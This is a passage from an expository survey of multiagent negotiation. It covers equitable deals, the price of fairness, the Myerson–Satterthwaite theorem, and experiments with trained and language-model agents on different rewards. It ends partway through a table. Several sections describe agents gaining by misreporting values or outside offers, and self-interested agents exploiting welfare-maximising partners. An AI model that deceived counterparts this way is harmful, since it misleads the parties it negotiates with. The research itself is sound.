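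### Equitable deals

An obvious rule for agents that care about fairness is to accept deals that reduce inequality. Economists call a two-party deal a *Pigou–Dalton transfer* if it narrows the gap between the parties' payoffs and leaves their combined payoff unchanged. (A looser version also allows the combined payoff to rise.)

This rule can miss the highest minimum payoff. In the earlier example of a swap that an inequality-averse agent would refuse, the two agents start with payoffs of 3 and 7, and swapping their items would give them 12 and 5. The only other allocations give both items to one agent, for payoffs of (15, 0) or (0, 17). The starting gap of 4 is the smallest of the four, so no deal can reduce it. Agents that accept only Pigou–Dalton transfers therefore stay at a minimum of 3, although the swap would raise it to 5.

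Endriss and colleagues propose a different rule, under which a deal is *equitable* if the lowest payoff among its parties is higher afterwards than before. The swap is equitable because the lower of the two payoffs rises from 3 to 5, even though the gap between them widens to 7. Every Pigou–Dalton transfer is also equitable.

The first step in proving that equitable deals end at the highest possible minimum payoff is to show that any deal that raises the minimum across all agents is equitable. The worst-off agents must be parties to such a deal, because a bystander's payoff can't change. So the lowest payoff among the parties before the deal is also the lowest overall. After the deal, every party has at least the new, higher overall minimum, so the lowest payoff among the parties has risen.

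An equitable deal does not always raise the lowest payoff among all agents, because two well-off agents can make one that does nothing for a poorer bystander. The proof therefore needs a finer measure of progress than the minimum, and it uses leximin. Let α be the lowest payoff among the parties before an equitable deal. Any agent with less than α is a bystander, so its payoff does not change. At least one party starts at exactly α, and every party ends up above it. When all the payoffs are listed from lowest to highest, the entries below α are unchanged, fewer entries equal α, and the rest are higher than α. The first entry that changes is therefore an increase, which makes the new list better by leximin.

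Every equitable deal improves the allocation by leximin, so the agents can't repeat an allocation and must eventually stop. If another allocation then had a higher minimum, a deal leading to it would be equitable, so the agents would not have stopped.

In the delivery example, this can correct an early mistake. If firms 1 and 2 first agree to split 0.76 equally, the deal is equitable because each gains 0.38 instead of zero. If they can reopen the agreement, moving to an equal three-way split is also equitable because the lowest gain among the three rises from zero to 0.29. Under the rules of the delivery negotiation, the first deal is final, so firm 3 would remain excluded.

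### What the parties cannot see

Requiring every deal to raise the minimum payoff across all agents would mean checking the payoffs of agents outside the deal. Suppose a deal changes the payoffs of its two parties from 4 and 6 to 5 and 6. If the only other agent has 8, the overall minimum rises from 4 to 5. If that agent has 2, the minimum stays at 2. The parties' own payoffs are the same in both cases, so a rule based on those payoffs alone cannot distinguish them.

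The total avoids this problem because the bystander's payoff cancels out of the comparison, so the deal raises the total by 1 whatever the bystander has. Leximin comparisons don't depend on the bystander's payoff either. Economists call this property *separability*, and the minimum lacks it.

One remedy is to require the worst-off agent to take part in every deal. Endriss and colleagues point out that all agents would then have to announce their payoffs before any two of them could trade, which defeats the purpose of negotiating in small groups.

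The equitable rule avoids this and also gives agents a reason to make deals when the group's lowest payoff can't rise. In the earlier case, where a deal would change three agents' payoffs from (4, 5, 2) to (10, 10, 2), equitable agents would sign because the lower of the two parties' payoffs rises from 4 to 10.

The drawback is that the agents can't tell when they have finished. In an example from the paper, agent 3 starts with two items, and the agents' payoffs are (0, 6, 9.5). Giving one item to agent 1 changes the payoffs to (5, 6, 8.5), which raises the minimum to 5, the highest possible. Giving the other item to agent 2 then changes them to (5, 6.5, 8). This second deal is also equitable, but it leaves the minimum at 5. The agents could also have made it first, while agent 1's payoff was still 0.

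Equitable deals can also lower the total payoff when the minimum can't improve. In the earlier example with two items and three agents, someone always gets nothing. If agent 2 starts with both items, the payoffs are (0, 17, 0). Agent 2 could give one item to agent 1, for (5, 2, 0), and the two could then swap, for (3, 4, 0). Both deals are equitable, and no equitable deal remains, but the total has fallen from 17 to 7. Agents that used leximin to compare the parties' payoffs would continue with two more gifts, one from agent 1 to agent 3, for (0, 4, 6), and then one from agent 2 to agent 1, for (5, 0, 6), which raises the total to 11. Neither gift is equitable, because each leaves the giver with nothing.

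### When two-party deals are not enough

All three guarantees depend on agents being able to make deals of any size. *Simple negotiation schemes for agents with simple preferences* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet, 2009) gives an example in which they fail when deals are limited to two parties. Three agents each hold one item, with the following payoffs:

| Agent | Holds | Payoff from item 1 | Payoff from item 2 | Payoff from item 3 |
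|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Item 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | Item 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Item 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

An agent that holds no items, or more than one, gets nothing. Each agent starts with a payoff of 4 and could get 5 if all three passed their items around the ring. This would raise every agent's payoff, the total and the minimum, so agents with any of the three objectives would agree to it. But if only two agents swap, one gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Their combined payoff falls from 8 to 5, so side payments can't make both better off, and the lower payoff falls from 4 to 0, so the swap isn't equitable.

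Less myopic agents could escape by accepting a temporary loss. If agents 1 and 3 swapped first, agent 3 would drop to zero, but a swap between agents 2 and 3 would then bring both to 5. Agent 3 would be taking a risk, however. Dunne (2011) argues in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* that an agent may sensibly refuse a temporary loss because the later deals that would make up for it might never come. Where side payments are possible, agent 2 could also demand most of agent 3's gain for completing the sequence.

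The ring is one case of a general theorem. Endriss and colleagues prove that, for any deal that does not split into separate deals between separate groups of agents, there are payoffs and a starting allocation for which agents can't reach the best outcome without making that exact deal. This holds under each of the three acceptance rules.

One construction proves all three cases. Every agent gets a payoff of 1 for the bundle it would hold after the chosen deal, and every agent except one also gets a payoff of 1 for the bundle it holds at the start. All other bundles are worth 0. With *n* agents, the deal raises the total payoff from *n* − 1 to *n* and the minimum from 0 to 1. Because the deal can't be split up, any other allocation leaves at least one agent with a bundle worth 0, so the total is at most *n* − 1 and the minimum is 0. The chosen deal is therefore the only one that raises the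 total or the minimum, and the only one that helps any agent without hurting another.

So no protocol that limits the size of deals can always reach the best outcome, at least with myopic agents. The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't show how often agents would get stuck in practice.

Even when deals between fewer agents can achieve the same reallocation, they may take a very long time. Dunne constructs cases in which *k* agents could complete a reallocation in one deal, but would need exponentially many deals if at most *k* − 1 could take part in each, and could never complete it if at most *k* − 2 could. Each deal must be acceptable to the agents at the time.

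### Items whose values add up

Single-item deals are enough to reach the maximum total if agents can make side payments and every agent values a bundle at the sum of its items' separate values. The total is then the sum of what each item is worth to its holder. If it is below the maximum, some item is worth more to another agent than to its holder. Selling the item to that agent raises the total, and a suitable price makes both agents better off.

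The two items that agent 1 sold for 7.5, for example, had to be sold together. They are worth 2 and 3 to agent 1 separately, but 7 as a pair. Agent 1 would lose 4 or 5 in value by selling just one, which is more than the 3 that agent 2 would gain.

Chevaleyre and colleagues show that the result for additive valuations can hardly be extended. It still holds if agents also assign a fixed value to holding nothing. But if even one agent's valuations depart from this pattern, there are additive valuations for the other agents and a starting allocation from which two-party deals do not reach the maximum, even if the two parties can trade any number of items at once. Some groups with more complicated valuations will still reach the maximum, but checking whether a particular group will is computationally intractable in general.

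Without money, single-item deals still reach the maximum total welfare in a narrower case, where each agent values each item at either 1 or 0 and values a bundle at the sum of its items. An agent that values an item at 0 loses nothing by giving it to an agent that values it at 1.

The minimum is harder to maximise even in that simple case. Suppose agent 1 needs item *a* and holds nothing. Agent 2 needs *a* and *b*, and holds *a*. Agent 3 needs *b* and *c*, and holds both. The payoffs are (0, 1, 2), and their total of 3 is the maximum. If agent 2 gave *a* to agent 1 while agent 3 gave *b* to agent 2, each agent's payoff would be 1. But neither gift is equitable by itself, because the first would leave agent 2 with nothing and the second would leave agent 3 with 1, no better than agent 2 had before. Fairness-maximising agents may therefore need a protocol that allows larger deals than welfare-maximising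 agents need for the same items.

### How much the guarantees depend on the assumptions

The proofs that dealing must stop require a finite number of allocations. If agents were dividing something continuous, such as land, they could keep making smaller and smaller improvements without ever reaching the best division.

There are finitely many allocations, but ten agents can divide twenty items in 10²⁰ ways, and the guarantees assume that the agents will find an acceptable deal whenever one exists. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* points out that finding an allocation with the maximum total is NP-hard, so negotiation doesn't make the underlying problem any easier. Restricting agents to single-item deals doesn't necessarily help them plan either. According to Dunne, even with two agents, it is NP-hard to decide whether a series of such deals, each raising the total, leads to a given allocation.

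For the proofs to hold, agents must also go ahead with any deal that benefits them. In practice, an agent might hide how much it wants an item to get a better price, and lose the deal. A patient agent might turn down a good deal because it expects a better one. Because the theorems describe agents that are selfish about which deals they accept but don't bargain strategically, the theorems are a poor guide to how agents trained to get the best possible price will behave.

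In their 2005 overview, Endriss and colleagues also list the simplifications that trading costs nothing, payoffs don't change during the negotiation, and no agents join or leave. If it cost more than 3 to arrange the sale of the item worth 4 to one agent and 7 to the other, for example, there would be no gain left to share.

### Deals that affect bystanders

The most important assumption for comparing objectives is that a deal leaves bystanders' payoffs unchanged. Without it, self-interested agents may sign deals that lower the total payoff and refuse deals that raise it. Suppose two agents each gain 3 from a swap that lowers a third agent's payoff by 10. They sign, and the total falls by 4. If the two agents each lost 3 and the third gained 10, the total would rise by 4, but the two would refuse unless the third joined the deal and paid them.

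A sequence of deals may never end. In an invented example, three agents trade a single machine, and their payoffs depend on who has it.

| Holder of the machine | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If agent 1 gives the machine to agent 2, agent 1's payoff rises from 1 to 2 and agent 2's from 0 to 1, while agent 3's falls by 2. Agents 2 and 3 then both gain if agent 2 passes the machine to agent 3, and agents 3 and 1 both gain if agent 3 passes it back to agent 1. Self-interested agents could therefore pass it around forever. Agents following the equitable rule could too, because the lower of the two parties' payoffs rises from 0 to 1 each time.

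Agents that counted everyone's payoff would leave the machine where it was, because the total is always 3 and the minimum is always 0. Agents that sign a deal exactly when it raises the total across all agents, bystanders included, will end at the maximum total, provided that they know how each deal affects bystanders and can make deals of any size. Self-interested agents can also reach that maximum if everyone affected must be a party to the deal and can pay or receive money. In the machine example, agent 3 would have to receive more than 2 to agree to the first transfer, but the other two gain only 2 between them, so the transfer would not happen.

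The three guarantees don't hold in the commitment game of Benac and colleagues, where deals do affect bystanders. Players there will not cycle through the same deals, because their commitments are binding, but an early deal can permanently rule out the best outcome.

### Envy as a standard of fairness

Under some standards of fairness, whether a deal is fair can depend on agents outside it, even when their payoffs stay the same. An allocation is *envy-free* if no agent would prefer another agent's bundle to its own. A deal between two agents can make a third envious by giving one of them a bundle that the third would rather have. Endriss and colleagues explain that agents therefore can't judge whether a deal reduces envy by looking only at its parties' payoffs. If two agents both want a single item, no envy-free allocation exists.

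Negotiation can still lead to an envy-free allocation under some conditions. *Reaching Envy-free States in Distributed Negotiation Settings* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues, 2007) sets up a negotiation that leads to an envy-free allocation with the maximum total welfare. *Distributed Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet, 2016) identifies further conditions for reaching envy-free allocations and extends the model to agents that can deal only with their contacts in a social network.

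Requiring every intermediate allocation to be fair can prevent agents from reaching a fair final allocation. In *Reachability of Fair Allocations via Sequential Exchanges*, Igarashi, Kamiyama and colleagues (2023) use a weaker standard of fairness, under which an agent may envy another only if removing a single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. They show that agents sometimes can't move from one allocation that meets this standard to another through exchanges that never violate it, even when there are only two agents. Two agents can always do so if they value the items identically, or if each item is worth either 1 or 0 to each of them.

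## What the total and the minimum cost, and how false reports distort them

Agents that maximise the total payoff may leave someone with nothing, while raising the lowest payoff as far as possible may mean giving up much of the total. Researchers have worked out how large these losses can get when a planner knows every party's payoff. But negotiating agents often have to rely on what the parties tell them, and both objectives give self-interested parties a reason to lie.

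### The price of fairness

Of the four invented agreements A to D, the one with the highest minimum has a total of 15, while the highest total is 20. Choosing the fairer agreement therefore lowers the total by 25%. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) calls this percentage loss the price of fairness and proves how large it can be.

One of their examples, a data network with two links in a row, shows where the loss comes from. Each link can carry one unit of data. Party 1 uses the first link, party 2 uses the second, and party 3 needs both. A party's payoff is the amount of data it sends.

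| What the planner maximises | Payoffs | Total | Minimum | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | – |
| Nash product | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 1.67 | 0.33 | 17% |
| Minimum | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

Each unit that party 3 sends reduces what each of the other two parties can send by one unit. Maximin increases party 3's amount until all three parties send the same amount, while the Nash product stops increasing it before that point.

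The worst case gets worse as the number of parties *n* grows. Bertsimas and colleagues call the rule that maximises the Nash product *proportional fairness*. Their limit on its worst case is not always exact, and *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) replaces it with a slightly lower one.

| Parties | Maximin: 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² | Proportional fairness: 1 − (2√n − 1)/n | Proportional fairness, exact limit |
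|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% | 46.7% |

In a worst case for ten parties, five need a tenth of a shared resource for each unit of payoff, and the other five need all of it. If no party can get more than 1, the highest possible total is 5.5. Maximin gives each party 0.18, for a total of 1.8.

To prove the result for maximin, scale the payoffs so that each party's highest possible payoff is 1, and let φ be the highest payoff that all *n* parties can have at once. Maximin then yields a total of at least nφ. If the parties can reach any mixture of two possible outcomes, there are weights, adding up to 1, for which no outcome has a weighted average payoff above φ. No weight is larger than φ, because each party could get 1 in some outcome. The weighted average shortfall from 1 is at least 1 − φ, so the unweighted shortfalls add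 up to at least (1 − φ)/φ, and no total can exceed n + 1 − 1/φ. Maximin therefore yields at least nφ/(n + 1 − 1/φ) of the highest possible total. This fraction is smallest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

These limits depend on three assumptions. One is that a planner knows all the payoffs and controls the outcome. The limits therefore compare the best outcomes under each objective, not the outcomes that negotiating agents would reach.

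Another is that mixtures of outcomes are possible. Suppose two parties can give a prize to one of them, for payoffs of (1, 0) or (0, 1), or split it wastefully, leaving each with 0.01. A maximin agent chooses the split and loses 98% of the total. A coin toss would give each party 0.5 on average and lose none of the total, but an agent that judges fairness by the final outcome would reject it because one party always ends up with zero.

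The last assumption is that every party has the same highest possible payoff. Suppose two parties can divide a resource in any proportion, and all of it is worth 100 to party 1 but only 1 to party 2. Maximin gives each party a payoff of 0.99 and loses 98% of the highest possible total. Bertsimas and colleagues avoid this by dividing each party's payoff by its own maximum before applying maximin. Each party then gets half of its maximum, 50 and 0.5, and the loss is 49.5%. Their limits on the loss for parties with unequal maximums apply only to this scaled version of maximin.

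Fairness can also be free, as in the delivery example, where every split of the three-firm gain has the same total.

### What maximising the total costs the worst-off party

*On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) measures the opposite loss with the *price of efficiency*, the percentage by which the worst-off party's payoff falls short of the highest minimum available. In the data network, maximising the total cuts the minimum from 0.5 to zero, so the price of efficiency is 100%.

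The 2012 paper also covers intermediate objectives, which maximise the sum of xᵢ^(1 − α)/(1 − α). Setting α to 0 gives the total, values close to 1 give the Nash product, and very large values give maximin. With four parties, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 20% of the total requires an α no higher than about 1. Guaranteeing the same limit for the minimum requires an α of about 3, so no setting can guarantee both.

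Actual losses can be much smaller than the worst case. The researchers tested the objectives on flight records for four airlines, covering about 4,000 flights a day among 54 airports. An airline's payoff was the reduction in its delays compared with the existing first-come, first-served rule. On two days of bad weather, maximising the total would have cut delays by roughly 10%, but some airlines would have gained nothing. Maximin gave the airlines nearly equal reductions, with a relatively small loss in the total. An airline that expects to gain nothing has little reason to support a change, and the 2011 paper suggests that unfairness is why most proposals to minimise total delay have never gone into use.

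### Comparing one party's payoff with another's

Adding up payoffs, or looking for the lowest, makes sense only if a unit of payoff means the same thing for every party. If deal X gives two parties gains of (6, 1) and deal Y gives them (3, 3), X has the higher total, 7 against 6, and Y has the higher minimum, 3 against 1. Multiplying the second party's gains by 6 doesn't change either party's preferences, but X becomes (6, 6) and Y becomes (3, 18). Y now has the higher total, 21 against 12, and X has the higher minimum, 6 against 3.

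| Rule | Choice with the original numbers | Choice after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | X | Y |
| Highest minimum | Y | X |
| Highest Nash product | Y | Y |
| Highest minimum share of each party's best gain | Y | Y |

The change raises the Nash product from 6 to 36 for X and from 9 to 54 for Y. Rescaling one party's gains multiplies every deal's product by the same number, so the ranking can't change. A self-interested agent's ranking doesn't change either, because the agent never compares its payoff with anyone else's.

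The rescaling is legitimate if payoffs only describe preferences. Economists often infer payoffs from choices between gambles, which show how a party's possible gains compare with each other, but not with another party's gains. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a split in bargaining theory between the view that payoffs only describe preferences and the view that they have a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay.

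John Nash's 1950 solution takes the first view. Nash showed that for two parties, only the product rule meets four conditions:

- It picks a Pareto-optimal outcome.
- It treats the parties alike if their situations are alike.
- It ignores the units and starting points of their payoffs.
- It does not change its choice when other options disappear.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 solution, the last rule in the table, replaces the fourth condition with one about what happens when a party's opportunities improve. Its outcome also doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's utility.

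The egalitarian solution, which gives all parties the highest equal gain available, needs comparable units. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) extends it to gains in any fixed ratio, and *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends it to negotiations in which subgroups can make their own deals. Maximising the total payoff also requires comparable units. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a planner who is rational about risk, and indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, must maximise a weighted sum of payoffs. His argument does not determine the weights, and setting them all to 1 assumes the units are already comparable.

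One reply to the objection is that many payoffs have real units, which can't be rescaled for one party alone. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives the examples of money, minutes of delay and years of life gained from a transplant. This reply works if the agent's task is to equalise the money or the minutes, but it doesn't show that £100 matters equally to a large firm and a small one.

Another reply is to measure each party's gain as a share of its best possible gain, but an irrelevant option can then change the result. In the table, Y beats X because its lowest share is 1/2, against 1/3 for X. Adding a clearly unfair third deal, with gains of (12, 0), doubles party 1's best possible gain. Y's lowest share then falls to 1/4, below X's 1/3, so X wins.

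A designer can also state the exchange rate, as Kalai's fixed ratios allow. For example, an agent might count one hour of a patient's waiting time as equal to £20 of a hospital's costs, and others can then dispute that figure. An agent that simply adds up two scores also assumes an exchange rate but leaves it unstated.

### What each objective gives parties a reason to lie about

Suppose a welfare-maximising agent has one item to give away. One party values it at 6. Another values it at 3 but claims 10, and gets it. Total welfare is 3 instead of 6. Exaggeration works because the agent favours whoever seems to gain most.

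With a fairness-maximising agent, a party can gain by understating what it holds. Suppose the agent has 10 units to divide between two parties that already hold 6 and 4. If both are honest, it gives them 4 and 6, and each ends up with 10. If the first party claims to hold nothing, the agent gives it 7 and the other party 3, which would leave both with 7 if the claim were true. They actually end up with 13 and 7. If both claim to hold nothing, each receives 5 and they end up with 11 and 9, so the party that began with more stays ahead.

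Changing the units in which a party's utility is measured doesn't affect which outcome maximises the Nash product, but lying can. An agent that maximises the product would split £10 equally between two parties with no other options. If one of them falsely claims to have an outside offer worth £4, the agent maximises (x − 4) × (10 − x), where x is that party's share, and gives that party £7. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) discusses another kind of exploitation, which affects agents that adapt their idea of fairness to suit a partner.

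### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Self-interested agents don't need to believe one another's claims, but they can lose deals by hiding what they would accept. The proofs about sequences of deals leave out this possibility. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) shows that private information can make it impossible for such agents to complete every worthwhile trade.

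In their model, a seller owns one indivisible item that a buyer wants. Each knows what the item is worth to itself but not to the other. The two values are independent, each could lie anywhere within a known range, and the ranges overlap. Both parties are neutral about risk, and each one's payoff is simply the item's value to it, if it has the item, plus or minus any money. No bargaining procedure can then have all four of these properties:

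- Each party does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever the item is worth to it.
- No outsider puts in money.
- The buyer gets the item exactly when it values the item more than the seller does.

Requiring honesty doesn't exclude the outcomes of ordinary haggling, because a mediator can reproduce them. Suppose each party in a bargaining game is already playing its best strategy against the other's. A mediator could ask both for their values and then carry out what they would have done. Neither party could gain by lying to the mediator, because it could then also have gained by playing differently in the original game.

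The difficulty is giving both sides a reason to report their values honestly. Suppose they trade whenever the buyer's stated value is higher than the seller's, with the buyer paying the seller's stated value and the seller receiving the buyer's. Neither can improve its own price by lying, and each gains the full difference between the two values. But the seller receives more than the buyer pays, so someone else has to cover the gap. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the gap averages 1/6, equal to the entire expected gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

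Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this example completes a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. One such procedure is a simple game in which both parties name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of 0.5 asks for about 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. Overall, about 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the trades with the least to gain, so they account for only about 16% of the possible gain.

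Self-interested agents can therefore fail to reach a deal that would benefit both, even when neither makes a mistake. A more capable negotiator can't remove this loss while the values stay private and both parties can walk away. Two agents that each maximised the combined payoff could avoid it, because they would have no reason to mislead each other. The loss remains if a welfare-maximising mediator depends on reports from self-interested parties. The theorem covers one buyer and one seller, so it doesn't show how much is lost when several parties compete.

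It also has exceptions. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade can be possible when the parties are sufficiently risk-averse, or when their wealth affects how much they value the item strongly enough.

### Verification, truthful mechanisms and payoff floors

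The most direct remedy for false reports is to check the payoffs. An agent can ask for evidence of what a party already holds, which would expose the false claim to hold nothing. Airline delays are also easy to verify. How much someone wants an item is much harder to check, so verification helps most when payoffs depend on recorded facts rather than preferences.

A *truthful mechanism* makes lying unprofitable instead. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The party that values the item at 3 and bids 10 would win it, pay 6 and lose 3. More general versions charge each party for the loss its presence causes the others, which aligns its interest with the total. They don't align it with the minimum, so a party could still gain by pretending to be poor. These mechanisms also need someone outside the bidding to take the money.

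Agents may not behave as the mechanism intends. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions of this general type with each of two language models. One model bid its true value every time, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials. The second model's bids were still close enough that the item always went to the right bidder. The researchers also tried a three-party fair-allocation task, but only 4.2% of the runs succeeded, too few to draw conclusions about honesty under a fairness objective.

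They also tested a software layer for bargaining that checks each message against the rules before delivering it. The layer made outcomes more consistent. Such a check can block an offer that breaks the rules, but not a false value in an offer that follows them.

A fixed price is a simpler truthful mechanism. Neither party can influence the price, so each only says whether it will trade. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, a price of 0.5 captures 75% of the possible gain, compared with about 84% for the best procedure. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gain whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. But Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, find that an impossibility result applies again when the parties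 trade several units or several kinds of goods.

An agent can also protect itself with a *floor*, a payoff below which it refuses to go however much the deal seems to help others. In the example with 10 units to divide, suppose the second party's agent insists on a final payoff of at least 9, which is its 4 plus half of the new units. The first party then gets 11 by lying instead of 13. That is still more than the 10 it would get by being honest, but the second party loses only 1 instead of 3. The drawback is that the floor also hurts a party whose claim of poverty is true. If the first party really held nothing, maximin would give both parties 7, but with the floor the first party gets 5 and the second gets 9.

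A floor set at each party's disagreement payoff gives up less of the total but protects the parties less. It would not have helped here, because the second party still gets 7, which is above its disagreement payoff of 4. If every party has this floor, the negotiation also meets the theorem's condition that nobody expects to lose by taking part. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier researchers had found efficient procedures in which parties report honestly and no subsidy is needed, but some parties may expect to do worse under them than if they had never traded.

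## Experiments with agents trained on different rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent plays a game many times, and training makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. A designer can therefore set an agent's objective by choosing its reward. Unlike the agents in the proofs, a trained agent can learn to hold out, bluff or concede, depending on what earned more reward in earlier games.

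The experiments that compare rewards directly have only two parties, so the agents decide what to offer and accept but not whom to approach. Evidence on how agents choose partners comes mainly from Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which every agent tries to win. None of these experiments trains an agent to maximise the minimum payoff.

### Rewarding the agent's own payoff or the total

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of small neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own values for the items, hidden from the other. They took turns to propose a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns without agreeing, both got nothing. In the self-interested pairs, each agent's reward was the value of the items it received.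 In the welfare-maximising pairs, called "prosocial" in the paper, each agent's reward was the sum of the two agents' payoffs.

The researchers also varied how the agents could communicate. Proposals were binding, because accepting one fixed the division. Messages were strings of up to six symbols with no preset meaning, and they did not bind the sender. When proposals were hidden, an agent had to accept or refuse its partner's proposal without seeing it.

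The table gives the total payoff as a share of the highest possible total. The figures are averages, except for one range that covers the middle half of the results.

| What the partner can see | Self-interested pairs | Welfare-maximising pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 81–95% | 93% |
| Messages only | 75% | **99%** |
| Both | 87% | 92% |
| Neither | 77% | 95% |

The welfare-maximising pairs did well even without communicating. One simple way to do this is for one agent to take everything it values at all, which can leave the other with very little.

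When self-interested agents could see each other's proposals, they ended up with roughly equal shares, each worth more than half the pool's total value to that agent. In one game, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. A pepper was worth 8 to both agents, while a cherry was worth 7 to agent A and only 3 to agent B. B proposed a division worth 38 to itself and 30 to A. A countered with one worth 52 to itself and 21 to B. B then gave up one more cherry than in its first proposal, and they settled at 37 for A and 35 for B. Because A valued the cherry more than B did, this raised their combined value from 68 to 72, out of a possible 77.

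Welfare-maximising agents make such concessions even when they don't need to. In another game, agent A first proposed to keep five cherries and the only strawberry, for payoffs of 44 to A and 28 to B. After a message from B, A offered B the strawberry, which was worth 9 to A and 10 to B. This changed the payoffs to 35 and 38, raising the total by just 1, which was enough to justify the concession under A's objective.

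The timing of the deadline affected self-interested agents much more than welfare-maximising ones. In the main experiment, the number of turns varied at random between 4 and 10, so delay was risky. When every game had exactly ten turns, self-interested agents that could see proposals used almost all ten and reached only 76% of the highest total. An agent that knows when the game will end can wait and then make a lopsided offer, which its partner must accept or get nothing. Welfare-maximising agents, which have no use for this tactic, reached 96%.

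### Why self-interested agents ignored free messages

Self-interested agents didn't negotiate when they could exchange only messages. They mostly repeated a single symbol and proposed to take everything, and which of them got the items was more or less random.

Suppose a symbol had come to mean "I value cherries highly". A self-interested agent would send it whenever doing so might bring more cherries, whether or not it was true, so its partner would have no reason to believe it. A binding proposal doesn't require trust, because the partner can judge the proposed division directly. Welfare-maximising agents have no reason to lie to each other, so they can communicate through non-binding messages.

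To check whether the messages meant anything, Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess the agents' hidden values from them. For welfare-maximising pairs, it guessed B's values correctly 81% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that saw no messages. For self-interested pairs, it was right only 25% of the time. A's messages revealed little in either type of pair, so in the welfare-maximising pairs B apparently described its values and A worked out the division.

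The researchers suspected that self-interested agents might learn to communicate if they played repeatedly and could punish lies. A later experiment with language models suggests that repetition isn't enough. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had two models play several rounds of a game in which they divided ten coins. In each round, each model had a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two hands determined which model valued a coin at 10 and which at 1. The models exchanged messages, then each requested a number of coins. If the requests totalled more than ten, the models received coins in proportion to their requests. The game revealed both hands before the next round, so each model could see whether the other had lied.

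Models trained on their own payoffs told each other the truth about their hands, but then both asked for all ten coins. Each got five, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Models trained on the sum of both payoffs used honest messages to give nearly all the coins to whichever model valued them more. In a single round, one model received about 100 and the other almost nothing, but because the roles varied between rounds, each averaged 49.9.

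### Meeting a partner with a different reward

A welfare-maximising agent is vulnerable to a self-interested one. Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten, in which either one or five members were welfare-maximising and the rest self-interested, then tested it with the welfare-maximising members. With proposals alone, a self-interested agent secured 76% to 88% of the value it could have obtained. When each partner also had an identifying tag, it secured 95% to 100%. For a welfare-maximising agent, the tags had mixed effects on the total value.

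The researchers assigned partners at random, so the experiment did not test partner choice. But the agents learned to tell from the tags which partners were welfare-maximising. If agents could choose their partners, both self-interested and welfare-maximising agents would have good reason to seek out welfare-maximising ones.

Piche and colleagues found a similar vulnerability in language models. When a model trained to maximise the sum of both payoffs was paired with one trained to maximise its own, the first averaged 17.5 and the second 50.6. Their total of 68.1 was higher than the 55 that two self-interested models reached, so the result still fit the first model's objective. But anyone the first model represented would have done better with a self-interested model, which averaged 27.5 against the same kind of partner.

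Piche and colleagues also tried *Advantage Alignment*, which teaches an agent to reciprocate. It adds a term to the agent's own reward. This term favours actions that help the partner if the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner if the agent has done worse. Two models trained this way averaged 41.6 with each other. Against a self-interested model, they averaged 26.2 and the self-interested model averaged 30.0, so they lost little by being willing to cooperate. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents.

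### A reward that penalises unequal payoffs

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, compared self-interested agents with what they called "fair" ones. Their fairness reward is a form of inequality aversion, taken from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

reward = xᵢ − a × max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ) − b × max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the agent's own payoff and xⱼ is its partner's. The number *a* sets the penalty for getting less than the partner, and *b* sets the penalty for getting more. Both are 0 for the self-interested agents and 0.75 for the inequality-averse ones. An inequality-averse agent's reward is 8 − 0.75 × 6 = 3.5 if it gets 8 and its partner gets 2, and 5 if they get 5 each.

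| Agreement (agent, partner) | Self-interested reward | Inequality-averse reward | Total | Minimum |
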